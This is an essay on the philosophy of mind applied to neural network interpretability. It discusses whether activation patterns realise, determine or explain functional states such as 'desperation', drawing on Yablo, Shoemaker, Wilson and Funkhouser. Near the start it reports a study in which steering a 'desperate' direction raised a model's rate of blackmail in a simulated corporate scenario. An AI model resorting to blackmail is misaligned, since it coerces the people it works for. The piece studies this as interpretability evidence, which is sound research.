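# Can a neural network's internal variables fix its functional states? Multiple realisation, determinables and the choice of dimensions

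## Fixing a functional state: the question and its terms

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying what happens inside them. Some of its recent explanations appeal to states with psychological names, such as "desperation" or "calm". These are functional states, which means that a state counts as desperation, in this usage, because of its causes and effects, whatever its make-up. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how functional states relate to the lower-level states underneath them. They mostly had pain and the brain in mind, but little in their arguments depends on brains.

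Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of internal activity that is present whenever a language model acts "desperate". The pattern might be the state itself, a specific form of it, or only something that accompanies it, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. In a similar real case, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found patterns for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the commentary *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), strengthening the "desperate" pattern and suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated corporate scenario from 22% to 72%.

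Strengthening the pattern makes the model act more desperately, whereas moving a barometer's needle does not cause a storm. This is evidence that the pattern does not merely accompany desperation. But the result does not settle whether the pattern is desperation itself or one form that desperation can take, because we would expect it in either case.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

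A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Roughly, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and uses it to produce a number, called the unit's activation on the given input. The activations of a whole layer form an activation vector, a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A language model computes a new vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its text. Activations and the speeds of molecules are both examples of lower-level variables, which are quantities that describe the parts of a system.

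*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes what a unit that stood for a single concept would look like. Its activation would be high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up would push the output towards blue things. Many units instead respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so researchers look for a direction, a fixed vector in activation space along which the network appears to encode a feature. One way to get a direction is to average the activations over many texts that have the feature and subtract the average over texts in general. The working assumption that features correspond to directions serves well for some features and fails for others.

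A probe reads a feature from a network's activations. It may be a small trained classifier or the projection of the activation vector onto the feature's direction, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and observes how its behaviour changes. For example, if a layer has two units, with an activation vector of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction changes the activation vector to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection to 4.6. The later layers then compute from the altered activations.

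A successful probe shows that information about a feature is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Even very simple representations can contain such information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses only averaged word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, and still reproduces much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded. Steering is better evidence of use, because it shows that a direction in the activations affects behaviour. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that it need not be the only structure in the network that matters for refusal, or capture everything about how the network represents refusal.

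### Functional states and their realisers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the cognitive system it belongs to, not its internal constitution. In the stock example, tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, the desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out. A realiser is a lower-level state that plays such a role in a given system. If the firing of certain nerve fibres has those causes and effects in humans, it realises pain in humans. Multiple realisation occurs when different lower-level states realise the same higher-level state.

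In 1967 Hilary Putnam used multiple realisation to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were identical to one physical-chemical kind, all these animals would have to be in a state of that kind whenever they were in pain. This is a risky empirical claim, and because the theory covers every mental kind, a single one with two different realisers is enough to refute it.

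Physical properties can also be multiply realised, and the same encyclopedia entry gives temperature as an example. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy, and in a plasma it is something else. A vacuum can also have a temperature, though it contains no molecules.

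Putnam's reasoning rules out the most ambitious answer about the desperate model, at least in its general form. A network with a different architecture has different units, so it cannot have the same activation pattern. If it nevertheless has a state with the same causes and effects, that state is desperation in the functional sense, and the pattern in the original model is not what desperation is. The pattern might still be what desperation is *in that model*. But Terence Horgan has suggested that a mental state could have several realisers even in one person at one moment, and something similar is possible in the two-unit layer. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) are different but have the same projection, 2.6. If the later layers respond only to the projection, the two vectors play the same role.

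### Three senses of "fix"

Whether activations fix a functional state depends on whether "fix" means necessitate, specify or explain.

A lower-level state necessitates a higher-level state if the higher-level state must be present whenever the lower-level state is. Philosophers often apply this idea to whole families of properties and call it supervenience. A-properties supervene on B-properties if any two possible things that are alike in every B-respect are also alike in every A-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) summarises this as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the interesting cases, the dependence runs only one way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, gives the example of an algorithm. The full details of a machine's implementation fix which algorithm it is running, but the same algorithm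 can run on a laptop or on a human with index cards.

For a neural network, the B-respects have to include more than the activation vector. A functional state consists partly in what it leads to, and the same vector would lead to different behaviour if the later layers had different weights. If the B-respects include the weights, the activations and the input, it is hard to see how functional states could differ without a difference in at least one of these.

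Specification requires more. A lower-level state specifies a functional state if having the lower-level state is a particular way of having the functional state, as being scarlet is a particular way of being red. Explaining a functional state means accounting for why it is there or for what happens because of it.

A property can necessitate a temperature without being a specific way of having that temperature. The motions of all the molecules in a gas necessitate its temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* points out that the temperature does not fix the motions, since the molecules can behave differently while the temperature stays the same. Being at 300 kelvin in a red flask also necessitates being at 300 kelvin, but it is not a specific way of being at that temperature, because the colour of the flask adds nothing about how hot the gas is.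 It is less clear whether the molecular motions are a specific way of being at 300 kelvin. They too seem to add nothing about how hot the gas is, because 300 kelvin is already an exact temperature. But the gas's being that hot consists in the motions and not in the colour of the flask, so a philosopher may still want to call the motions a way of being at 300 kelvin. Much of the dispute about functional states concerns cases of this kind.

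Supervenience is undemanding in other ways too. Being self-identical trivially supervenes on being an antique, because everything is identical to itself and so no two things can differ in that respect. A law also ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. Neither can vary without the other, but conducting heat well is not a way of conducting electricity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports wide agreement among philosophers that supervenience falls short of the dependence they were looking for. Showing that the network's lower-level state necessitates its desperation would therefore do little to answer the researcher's question.

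Necessitation also does not guarantee explanation. A supervenience claim is that two sets of properties vary together, which leaves open why they do. A complete lower-level description also contains much that makes no difference to what one wants to explain. James Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), and *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, a set of workshop comments from 2023, spells out the idea. Lower-level variables are irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on the higher-level ones, if the outcome stays the same under every lower-level change compatible with the fixed values of the higher-level variables. For instance, once the pressure, density and velocity of a fluid are given, further differences among its molecules do not affect much of its large-scale behaviour. This independence is a matter of degree, since the fluid equations still need a value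 for viscosity, which has to come from the lower level.

The test also applies to networks. Suppose that (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) lead to blackmail equally often, and that the same holds for any other pair of vectors with equal projections. Then the projection is the only feature of a vector that matters for explaining the blackmail. This would not settle whether (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) are two specific forms of desperation.

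### Determinables and determinates

The relation of red to scarlet has a technical vocabulary, which comes from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, in *Logic, Part I*, published in 1921. A determinable is a less specific property, such as colour or shape, and a determinate is a more specific way of having it, such as red or circular. The labels are relative, since red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet. Determination is the relation of a determinate to its determinable. (Some philosophers also use the word for the converse of supervenience, which is a different and weaker thing.)

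Johnson introduced the terms by comparing "Red is a colour" with "Plato is a man". Plato belongs with other men because they share the adjective "human". Johnson held that red, green and yellow share no such adjective, and that they belong together as colours because of the particular way they differ from one another. Red and blue are opposed, so a red surface cannot also be blue, whereas red and circular are merely distinct.

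The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* collects the features that philosophers now take to mark the relation. The main ones are these:

- A determinate is more specific, and more specific in respect of the determinable itself. To be scarlet is to be red in a particular way.
- Necessitation runs in one direction. Anything scarlet must be red, but a red thing could be crimson instead.
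- Determinates at the same level exclude one another. A red thing must have some exact shade, and it cannot have two shades all over at once.
- Determinates of one determinable are comparable. Red is closer to orange than to yellow.
- Determinate and determinable do not compete as causes. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet patch, the patch's being scarlet does not rob its being red of influence.

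One-way necessitation is the easiest of these to establish for a functional state and its realiser, but it is not enough by itself to show that one is a determinate of the other. "Red and round" necessitates "red" without being a determinate of it. Roundness adds what Johnson called a foreign adjective, one that belongs under another determinable, whereas scarlet is a more specific colour than red. Yellow also necessitates "yellow or angry", but, as John Searle observed in 1959, it is not a determinate of "yellow or angry" in the way it is a determinate of colour. The disjuncts of such a property can be wholly unlike one another, and one thing can have both.

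A pattern that occurs only when the model is desperate *and* writing about money would guarantee desperation, but it would not be a specific kind of desperation, just as "red and round" guarantees red but is not a shade of red. And if the realisers of desperation in different networks share nothing but their role, they may look more like an arbitrary list joined by "or" than like shades of one colour.

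Some of the marks have exceptions even among ordinary determinables. A sauce can be both sweet and sour, so tastes do not always exclude one another, and it is unclear whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or a hexagon. A critic who argues that realisation is not determination because realisers lack one of the marks must therefore also show that the mark is essential to determination.

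Johnson also held that a determinable can vary in several respects together. To say exactly which colour a thing has, one must give its hue, brightness and saturation. These can vary more or less independently, but no object has a hue without some brightness and saturation, so the colour is a single property and not a bundle of three. Philosophers now call such respects determination dimensions, or specification dimensions. A shade with all three values settled cannot be any more specific as a colour. Such a property is now called super-determinate, though Johnson used the word more loosely, for the more specific of any two properties.

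Two senses of "dimension" are easily confused when discussing networks. An activation space has one dimension for each unit, so a layer of a large model has thousands. The dimensions of a state such as desperation are the respects in which it can vary, and the number of units doesn't tell us how many there are or which they are. Perhaps desperation varies only in intensity, and the projection onto a single direction captures that. Then (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) are the same desperation to the same degree, and the difference between them is as irrelevant to desperation as the colour of the flask is to temperature. Or perhaps the difference between them should count as a further dimension of desperation, and they are two shades of it.

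### Four views and two disputes

Philosophers have taken four main positions on how a mental state relates to its realisers. Stephen Yablo holds that a realiser is a more specific form of the mental state, as scarlet is of red. Eric Funkhouser, who turned Johnson's dimensions into a geometry of property spaces, disagrees. He argues that realising a state is not a way of specifying it, because realisers can differ without differing at all with respect to the state they realise. Jessica Wilson lets each science set its own dimensions, so a pain specified as fully as psychology allows may be specified further in neuroscience. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim prefer to divide the state to match its mechanisms, so that pain in humans and pain in molluscs are identical to different things, as temperature in a gas and temperature in a solid are.

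One dispute is about what makes a lower-level variable a determination dimension of a higher-level state, and in particular whether the variable must figure in the laws about that state. Another is about whether a network's activations settle a single functional description of it. Describing a network as carrying out a computation requires a mapping from its activations to the states of that computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the question of which mappings are admissible is closely connected to the role of representation in computational explanation. If several incompatible mappings are admissible, the same pattern of activations may realise one functional state under one mapping and a different state under another.

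## The view that realisers are more specific versions of the states they realise

To solve a problem about causation, Stephen Yablo proposed that mental states are determinables of their realisers. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of water. His thirst seems to explain the movement. But the brain state that realises his thirst is enough, by way of nerves and muscles, to move his arm, so it is hard to see what the thirst itself contributes.

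Neural networks raise the same problem. A network's output follows by arithmetic from its input, activations and weights, perhaps with some random sampling at the end. A researcher who says that a model resorted to blackmail because it was desperate is citing a state that is not one of the quantities in that calculation.

### The exclusion problem

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, introduces the problem with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel. At dawn the boy points at his town and orders it to wake up, and when the courthouse clock booms, he takes the credit. In real life we would think him deluded, because the turning cogwheel and the swinging clapper already guarantee the boom. This judgement relies on the exclusion principle, on which X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X already guarantee it. But physical events in the boy's body also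 guarantee that his finger will move. By the same principle, if his decision is distinct from those events, it is causally irrelevant to the movement of his finger.

Jaegwon Kim used reasoning of this kind against philosophers who hold that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, sets out the problem as six premises that cannot all be true:

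1. Higher-level states depend on lower-level physical states that are present at the same time.
2. Both kinds of state are real.
3. Higher-level states have effects.
4. Higher-level states are distinct from the lower-level states they depend on.
5. Every lower-level physical effect has a purely lower-level physical cause.
6. An effect does not have two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases like that of two rocks hitting a window together.

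The same problem arises when the effect is mental. If thirst seems to cause a desire to drink, the brain state that realises the thirst causes the brain state that realises the desire, and that second state is enough for the desire to be present.

Philosophers have rejected each premise. Dualists reject the first and eliminativists the second. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that mental states have no effects, reject the third. Thomas Huxley held this view when he described the feeling of willing an act as a mere symbol of the brain state that causes the act. Kim rejects the fourth premise and identifies the thirst with the brain state. The British emergentists rejected the fifth because they thought some higher-level states have new powers of their own. Yablo, Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson reject the sixth. They think an effect can have two sufficient causes without mystery if the causes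 are closely enough related.

Kim's answer is the simplest, but multiple realisation is an obstacle to it, because pain cannot be identical to each of several different physical kinds. A weaker claim is that each particular episode of pain is identical to a particular brain event. Terence Horgan objected that an episode's being *pain* might then have nothing to do with its effects. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a word on a high note and shatters a glass, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word meant.

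Cynthia and Graham Macdonald were the first to bring determinables into this debate, in 1986. They suggested that a mental property and its realiser are two properties that share a single instance, much as a patch's redness and scarletness might. Wilson (2009) points out in *Determination, realization and mental causation* that they claimed only that the relation is analogous to determination. Horgan's objection still has some force against them, because a single instance would be as specific as scarlet, and one would still have to explain what its being red contributes.

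### Yablo's proposal

Yablo turned the analogy into a claim about what mental states are, in a 1992 article called "Mental Causation". He started from identity. If P is identical to Q, then for a thing to be P just is for it to be Q. If P determines Q, then for a thing to be P is for it to be Q in a specific way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modal condition that he drew from this. P determines Q only if

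- necessarily, everything that has P has Q, and
- possibly, something has Q without having P.

Scarlet and red meet both conditions, and so do pain and its realisers, on assumptions that many physicalists already accept. For pain, the first condition is that the realiser necessitates pain. The second amounts to multiple realisation, since a creature with a different nervous system could be in pain without the human realiser. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (2025) counts this fit as one of the two main attractions of Yablo's theory for physicalists, along with its treatment of mental causation.

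Earlier philosophers had usually required a conceptual connection as well. For example, anyone who understands "scarlet" can work out that scarlet things are red. Pain and nerve firings don't meet this requirement, because nobody can work out from the concept of a nerve firing that it is a way of being in pain. Yablo dropped the requirement by analogy with identity, since water may be identical to H₂O even though nobody could discover this by reflecting on the word "water". The change matters for networks too, because reflecting on a list of activations would never show that it amounts to desperation.

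Yablo did not think his modal condition was sufficient, since "red and round" also meets it. For particular events he used a stronger test based on essence, meaning the properties an event could not exist without. One event determines another if its essence includes everything in the other's essence and something more. Socrates' guzzling the hemlock determines his drinking it, because the guzzling had to be a drinking and also had to be fast. In his later paper Yablo calls the drinking an "intensive part" of the guzzling. Unlike a hand, which is part of a body because it takes up less space, the drinking is part of the guzzling because less has to be true for it to occur.

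The example that made the proposal famous is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's scarletness was enough to make her peck, and scarletness and redness are distinct properties, so the exclusion principle implies that the redness was irrelevant. But red is exactly what Sophie has learned to respond to, so this conclusion is absurd. The principle therefore needs an exception for determinables and their determinates, because a determinate no more deprives its determinable of influence than a whole deprives its parts. If pain is a determinable of the brain state that realises it, the same exception applies to pain.

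This is a good reply to the exclusion argument, but the Sophie example shows only that pain would be safe from exclusion if it were a determinable of its realiser, not that it is one. It also leaves open which of the two is the determinable. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* reverses Yablo's proposal and treats the felt qualities of experience as determinates of physical determinables. The reversed view deals with exclusion equally well, since determinates and determinables do not compete, whichever of them is mental. Yablo's reason for treating the mental state as the less specific one therefore has to come from multiple realisation.

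### Causes in proportion to their effects

Yablo also answers the objection that, even granting all this, the brain state is the real cause of a wince and there is no reason to count the pain as a cause. He replies that the pain is often the better candidate, because a cause should be proportional to its effect. It should include what the effect required and leave out what it didn't.

His precise version uses the idea of screening off. One candidate cause screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Yablo's principle is then that c causes e only if

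- no part of c screens c off from e, and
- c screens off from e everything that c is part of.

"Part" here means intensive part, so redness is part of scarletness. Sophie would still have pecked if the patch had been red without being scarlet, so redness screens off scarletness, and scarletness fails the first condition. Being coloured is part of being red, but Sophie would not have pecked at a patch that was coloured without being red, so redness meets the first condition. It also meets the second, at least as far as scarletness is concerned.

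Sophie's cousin Alice pecks only at scarlet. If the patch had been red without being scarlet, Alice would not have pecked, so redness does not screen off scarletness from her pecking, and the more specific property is the better cause. Which level proportionality favours therefore depends on the effect.

The case of pain and wincing resembles Sophie's. To the extent that I would still have winced if different neural activity had realised the pain, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is. Yablo borrows another example from W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Very many states of the cat's brain would count as wanting this, and Quine thought that no manageable anatomical description could pick out all and only those states. If the cat would have jumped in any of them, then a description of its actual brain state includes a great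 deal that the jump did not depend on.

How strictly to apply the principle is less clear. *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger claim in Yablo. The weaker is that "the red colour caused Sophie to peck" is preferable to "the scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck", and the stronger is that the first is true and the second false. The stronger claim fits badly with the rest of the view. If the scarlet colour did not cause the peck, then by the same reasoning the brain state did not cause the wince, and the physicalist loses the physical cause that the fifth premise was meant to provide. Russo (2013), in *A Defense of Nonreductive Mental Causation*, also objects that applying the requirement consistently would rule out most of our ordinary causal judgements. For example, we say that a stone broke a window by hitting it at ten metres a second, even if nine would have been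 enough. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* goes further and advises defenders of mental causation not to rely on proportionality at all.

The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to answer someone who sees no reason to count pain as a cause. Wilson (2009) describes a way for both properties to be causally relevant. If causal relevance means making a difference, then scarletness does not seem relevant to Sophie's pecking, although it still has a power that produces the peck. But Wilson thinks there are other ways of being relevant. Two properties might each be relevant to the same effect because they figure in different systems of laws that both cover it.

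Yablo's restriction to parts and wholes is also important. Without it, a cause would have to screen off *every* other candidate, and no other candidate could screen it off. In a simple network whose layers run one after another, the activations of layer 10 affect the output only through layer 20. Given the activations of layer 20, those of layer 10 make no further difference to the output, so layer 10 could not be a cause of the output. Yablo finds a similar argument in Bertrand Russell, who used it against the whole notion of cause. He also estimates how often no candidate would survive, treating each question of whether one candidate screens off another as a coin toss. A candidate then survives a given rival with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the chance that none of n candidates survives is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, which is 56% for two candidates and 94% for four. Under Yablo's own principle,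 both layers can be causes because neither is part of the other.

### The same view in terms of powers

Yablo treats it as a truism that determinables and determinates do not compete. Shoemaker and Wilson try to explain why by appealing to powers. A power is a property's contribution to producing a type of effect in a type of circumstance. In Wilson's example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. Talking about powers does not require any particular theory of causation, since even someone who thinks causation is nothing but regularity can say which regularities a property figures in.

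A determinable has fewer powers than its determinates. A patch's being scarlet can get both Sophie and Alice to peck, but its being red can get only Sophie to peck, since a red patch might be burgundy. The patch has just one power to get Sophie to peck, and it has that power both by being red and by being scarlet. In 1999 Wilson suggested that determinables and determinates do not compete as causes because each power of the determinable is *identical* to a power of the determinate.

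Shoemaker applied the idea to realisation in 2001. His account uses conditional powers, which a property gives a thing only in combination with other properties. For example, being knife-shaped gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is also made of steel and the right size. According to Shoemaker, X realises Y if and only if the conditional powers Y gives are a subset of those X gives, and X is not a conjunctive property with Y as one of its conjuncts. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* reports his view that a realised property is always a determinable and its realisers are its determinates.

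*The Subset View of Realization* illustrates the condition with a physical property, P1, that has six powers, labelled A to F. To make this concrete, let P1 be a human realiser of pain, and suppose that the powers are these:

- A: to make the animal pull away from whatever is damaging it
- B: to make it guard the injury
- C: to make it avoid the place afterwards
- D: to leave a certain trace on an electrode
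- E: to release a certain chemical at the next nerve cell
- F: to warm the surrounding tissue slightly

Suppose also that an octopus has a different realiser, P2, with the powers A, B, C, G and H, where G and H involve a different trace and a different chemical. Pain has only the powers that P1 and P2 share, which are A, B and C. Pain is therefore distinct from both P1 and P2, since each has powers that pain lacks. When the human pulls away from a flame, pain and P1 are both sufficient causes of the movement, but a single power, A, produces it, and both properties have that power. By contrast, two rocks that hit a window together have two separate powers, and either rock would have broken the glass without the other. Wilson compares pain and its realiser to a plane and its wheels, which can both cause the runway to be touched without making the landing a coincidence.

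A state's powers cover only its effects, but a functional state also has characteristic causes. The inclusion is reversed for causes, since whatever causes P1 thereby causes pain, while an injury to the octopus causes pain without causing P1. A full account of a functional state would therefore need a condition on causes as well as Shoemaker's condition on powers.

Some critics doubt that overlapping powers remove the redundancy. *Causal powers, realization, and mental causation* (2007) raises a "piling problem": the mental property and its realiser both seem to bestow the same powers, so the subject gets them twice. Wilson can reply that there is only one power A, however many properties we associate with it. Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives make a related objection to determinables in general. If the determinate is enough to contribute the powers, it seems unnecessary to recognise a second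 property that contributes some of them again. The best reply is that pain separates powers A, B and C from D, E and F, which tells us what would have stayed the same under a different realiser. I think this is a good defence of mentioning pain in explanations, but it is less effective against someone who asks why we should count pain as a further property in the world.

The powers account also gives a reason to deny that pain is the disjunction "P1 or P2". Suppose that in some circumstance P1 would lead to one effect and P2 to another. Wilson argues that the disjunction then has two powers: it leads to the first effect if P1 is present without P2, and to the second if P2 is present without P1. P1 cannot have the second power, because P1 cannot be both present and absent. So the disjunction's powers, unlike pain's, are not a subset of P1's. This argument depends on counting "leads to the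 second effect if P2 is present without P1" as a single power, and someone who thinks pain is a disjunction may prefer to count differently.

### Wilson's clause about leftover powers

On Wilson's first definition of determination in terms of powers, P determines Q if and only if Q's powers are a non-empty proper subset of P's. "Non-empty" excludes properties with no effects, and "proper" ensures that P and Q are distinct.

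The definition is too broad. A red, round ball has the powers that come with being red and others that come with being round, such as the power to roll down a slope. The powers of "red" are therefore a proper subset of the powers of "red and round", so the definition wrongly makes "red and round" a determinate of red. Shoemaker excluded such cases by stipulation. In 2009 Wilson tried to explain what is wrong with them by adding a clause requiring that the powers P has and Q lacks not be, by themselves, the powers of any property.

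If we take the powers of being red away from those of being red and round, we are left with the powers of being round. Being round is a property in its own right, so the clause excludes being red and round as a determinate of red. If we take the powers of being red away from those of being scarlet, we are left with powers such as the power to get Alice to peck. Anything with that power must be scarlet, and so must also be able to get Sophie to peck. No property has the leftover powers on their own, so scarlet counts as a determinate of red.

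It is less clear what the clause implies about P1. The leftover powers are D, E and F. Perhaps another brain state could leave the same trace, release the same chemical and give off the same heat without making the animal pull away from anything. D, E and F would then look like the powers of a separate property, and P1 would look like pain *and* something else. A defender could reply that the other brain state would still have the conditional power to produce withdrawal if it had the right connections, so its powers are not just D, E and F. But then we can't apply the clause until we have listed all the conditional powers of both states, and nobody has such a list for a real brain state.

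### Properties that are more than their powers

Another objection is that powers may not be enough to tell properties apart. Some philosophers believe that each property has a quiddity, a nature separate from what it enables things to do. If pain has a quiddity, a brain state could give a creature all of pain's powers without the creature being in pain. Shoemaker's condition would then hold, but the realiser would not necessitate pain, as the first part of Yablo's modal condition requires it to. Andrew Melnyk and Brian McLaughlin have both raised difficulties of this kind.

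One way out is to deny that there are quiddities and hold that a property is nothing more than its powers. Shoemaker defends a controversial theory of this kind. In *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity*, Shoemaker (2011) recalls that in earlier work he took his account of realisation to need only the weaker claim that, within any one possible world, properties with the same causal profile are identical.

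Wilson replies that neither the presence of a scientific feature nor any truth that science could establish about it depends on quiddities. They are also irrelevant to the exclusion problem, which is about effects. I find this convincing for functional states, because a hidden nature that makes no difference to causes or effects could not be part of what makes a state desperation. Pain is harder, because many people think that how pain feels is essential to it and goes beyond what pain does. Wilson answers that differences in feeling make causal differences, so the powers already include them.

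### Activation patterns as ways of being desperate

In a network, the realiser has to be the activation vector together with the weights, since the vector alone does not necessitate desperation. This realiser can meet both parts of Yablo's condition, because any network with it would be desperate and another network could be desperate without it. On Yablo's view, the realiser would be one specific way of being desperate. Asking whether the realiser or the desperation caused the blackmail would then be like asking whether Sophie pecked because the patch was scarlet or because it was red.

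An explanation can legitimately cite either the desperation or the exact vector, and which is more useful depends on what one wants to explain. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) from the two-unit layer have the same projection onto the "desperate" direction, 2.6. If every vector with that projection leads to blackmail equally often, then desperation is proportional to the blackmail, whereas the exact vector includes detail that makes no difference to it. If the two vectors give slightly different probabilities for the next word, however, one has to cite the vector to explain the exact probability, as one has to cite scarlet to explain what Alice does. A researcher who has traced the calculation unit by unit has therefore not shown that desperation explains nothing.

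Wilson's clause about leftover powers is a problem for this view. Any vector in this layer is the sum of a part along the "desperate" direction, (0.6, 0.8), and a part at right angles to it, along (0.8, −0.6). For (3, 1) the second part is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8, and for (1, 2.5) it is −0.7. So having the vector (3, 1) is the same as having 2.6 along the first direction and 1.8 along the second. A layer can have either number without the other, just as a ball can be red without being round. If desperation depends only on the projection onto the "desperate" direction, then (3, 1) looks like desperation plus an independent property, and it would not be a determinate of desperation.

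A defender of Yablo could answer that hue and brightness also vary independently, yet a shade is not a hue with a separate property added. Likewise, the second number might be a respect in which states of desperation differ. Critics of Yablo deny this, arguing that two realisers can differ without differing *as* states of desperation. Wilson defends the claim by comparison with lights that look the same colour but have different spectra.

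## The view that realising a state is not a way of specifying it

Whether (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) are two forms of desperation depends on whether they differ *in desperation*. Eric Funkhouser's *The Determinable-Determinate Relation* (2006) proposes a new theory of determination, with a general account of which differences count. On this theory, realisers are not determinates of the states they realise, so Yablo cannot protect pain from the exclusion argument by treating it as a determinable of brain states.

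### Property spaces

Funkhouser finds the dimensions of a determinable X by asking how its determinates can differ "with regard to their X-ness". A review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of sounds, which can differ as sounds in pitch, volume and timbre. Two sounds can also come from different rooms, but that does not make them differ as sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as broadly empirical. Nobody could have worked out from the concept of colour alone that colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness.

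Each dimension then becomes an axis, with a discrete or continuous range of values, and the axes together form a property space. The whole space corresponds to the determinable, and each determinate is a region within it. A point has a definite value on every axis, so it corresponds to a super-determinate. Two things at the same point are exactly alike in the relevant respect, as two walls painted from one tin may be in colour, however much they differ in other ways.

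Determinables also have features that do not vary. Every triangle is a closed plane figure with three sides, and no triangle is more three-sided than another. Funkhouser's term for these is "non-determinable necessities", but "fixed features" is easier to remember. Aoyama, in *Determination in Yablo*, gives the definition that results. Property B determines property A if and only if

1. A and B have the same determination dimensions,
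2. B has the fixed features of A, and
3. B's region is a proper part of A's region, meaning that it lies inside A's region without filling it.

Aoyama applies the definition to red and scarlet using the Munsell system, which describes a colour by its hue, value (how light it is) and chroma (roughly, its saturation). Scarlet is 7R 5/14, meaning hue 7R, value 5 and chroma 14. Red also includes the other R hues, such as 2R and 9R, with any value and chroma. Red and scarlet therefore have the same three dimensions, and the fixed features of red, whatever they are, belong to scarlet too. Scarlet's point lies inside the region for red, which contains many other points, so scarlet determines red.

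For triangles, the dimensions are the lengths of the three sides. Each side must be shorter than the other two together, so (2, 2, 3) is in the space and (1, 1, 3) is not. Equilateral triangles occupy the part of the space where all three lengths are equal, and an equilateral triangle with sides of 2 cm is the point (2, 2, 2).

We need the condition on fixed features because different kinds of thing can vary in similar ways. Like a triangle, a rectangular box has three lengths, and in a cube they are equal. If we compared only the lengths, being a cube would look like a specific way of being a triangle. The condition prevents this, because a cube is not a plane figure with three sides.

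The model accounts for several marks of determination. Shades exclude one another because a thing can occupy only one point in the colour space, and red is closer to orange than to yellow because their regions are closer together. "Red and round" is not a determinate of red because it has shape as an additional dimension. But we can compare determinates in this way only if we know how to order them. Researchers have begun to identify the axes for smells, but it is less clear what the axes would be for a state such as desperation.

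### Why a realiser has no place in the space

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the central idea of Funkhouser's book is that determination and realisation are incompatible. Suppose that one type of neural activity realises pain in humans and another realises it in Martians. Pains can differ in intensity, so intensity is a dimension of pain. Neural activity varies in neuroscientific quantities, such as how often cells fire and how many fire at once. If these quantities are not dimensions of pain, the neural activity and the pain have different dimensions, so the neural activity fails the first of the three conditions and cannot be a determinate of pain.

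The firing rate could fix the intensity of pain in humans without being what intensity is. The intensity of human pain might depend on the firing rate, and the intensity of Martian pain on the pressure of a fluid. A human and a Martian could then have equally intense pains, although nothing in the Martian has a firing rate. This answers the objection that the firing rate seems to be a dimension of pain under another name if the intensity of human pain depends on it.

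Funkhouser also uses the example of belief, which he takes to vary in content and confidence. Suppose two people are both 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow. Their brains no doubt differ, but if content and confidence are the only dimensions of belief, their beliefs do not differ at all. A critic could add stubbornness as a third dimension, since one of them might hold the belief more stubbornly. But stubbornness is also psychological, and people with different brains could hold the belief equally stubbornly.

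This example is closer to the case of a language model than pain is. How a pain feels may be part of what makes it that pain, whereas people usually identify a belief by what it is about and what it leads someone to do.

### Realisers that do not differ mentally

Two other critics of Yablo reached a similar conclusion without using property spaces. Scarlet and crimson are both red, but they differ as reds. Douglas Ehring argued in 1996 that if two brain states were determinates of one mental state, they would likewise have to differ mentally. But Ehring wrote that, on the usual understanding of multiple realisation, they "will not differ mentally at all". Sven Walter made the same point in 2007. He took "multiply realisable" to mean that different physical realisers of a mental property can be exactly the same with respect to it.

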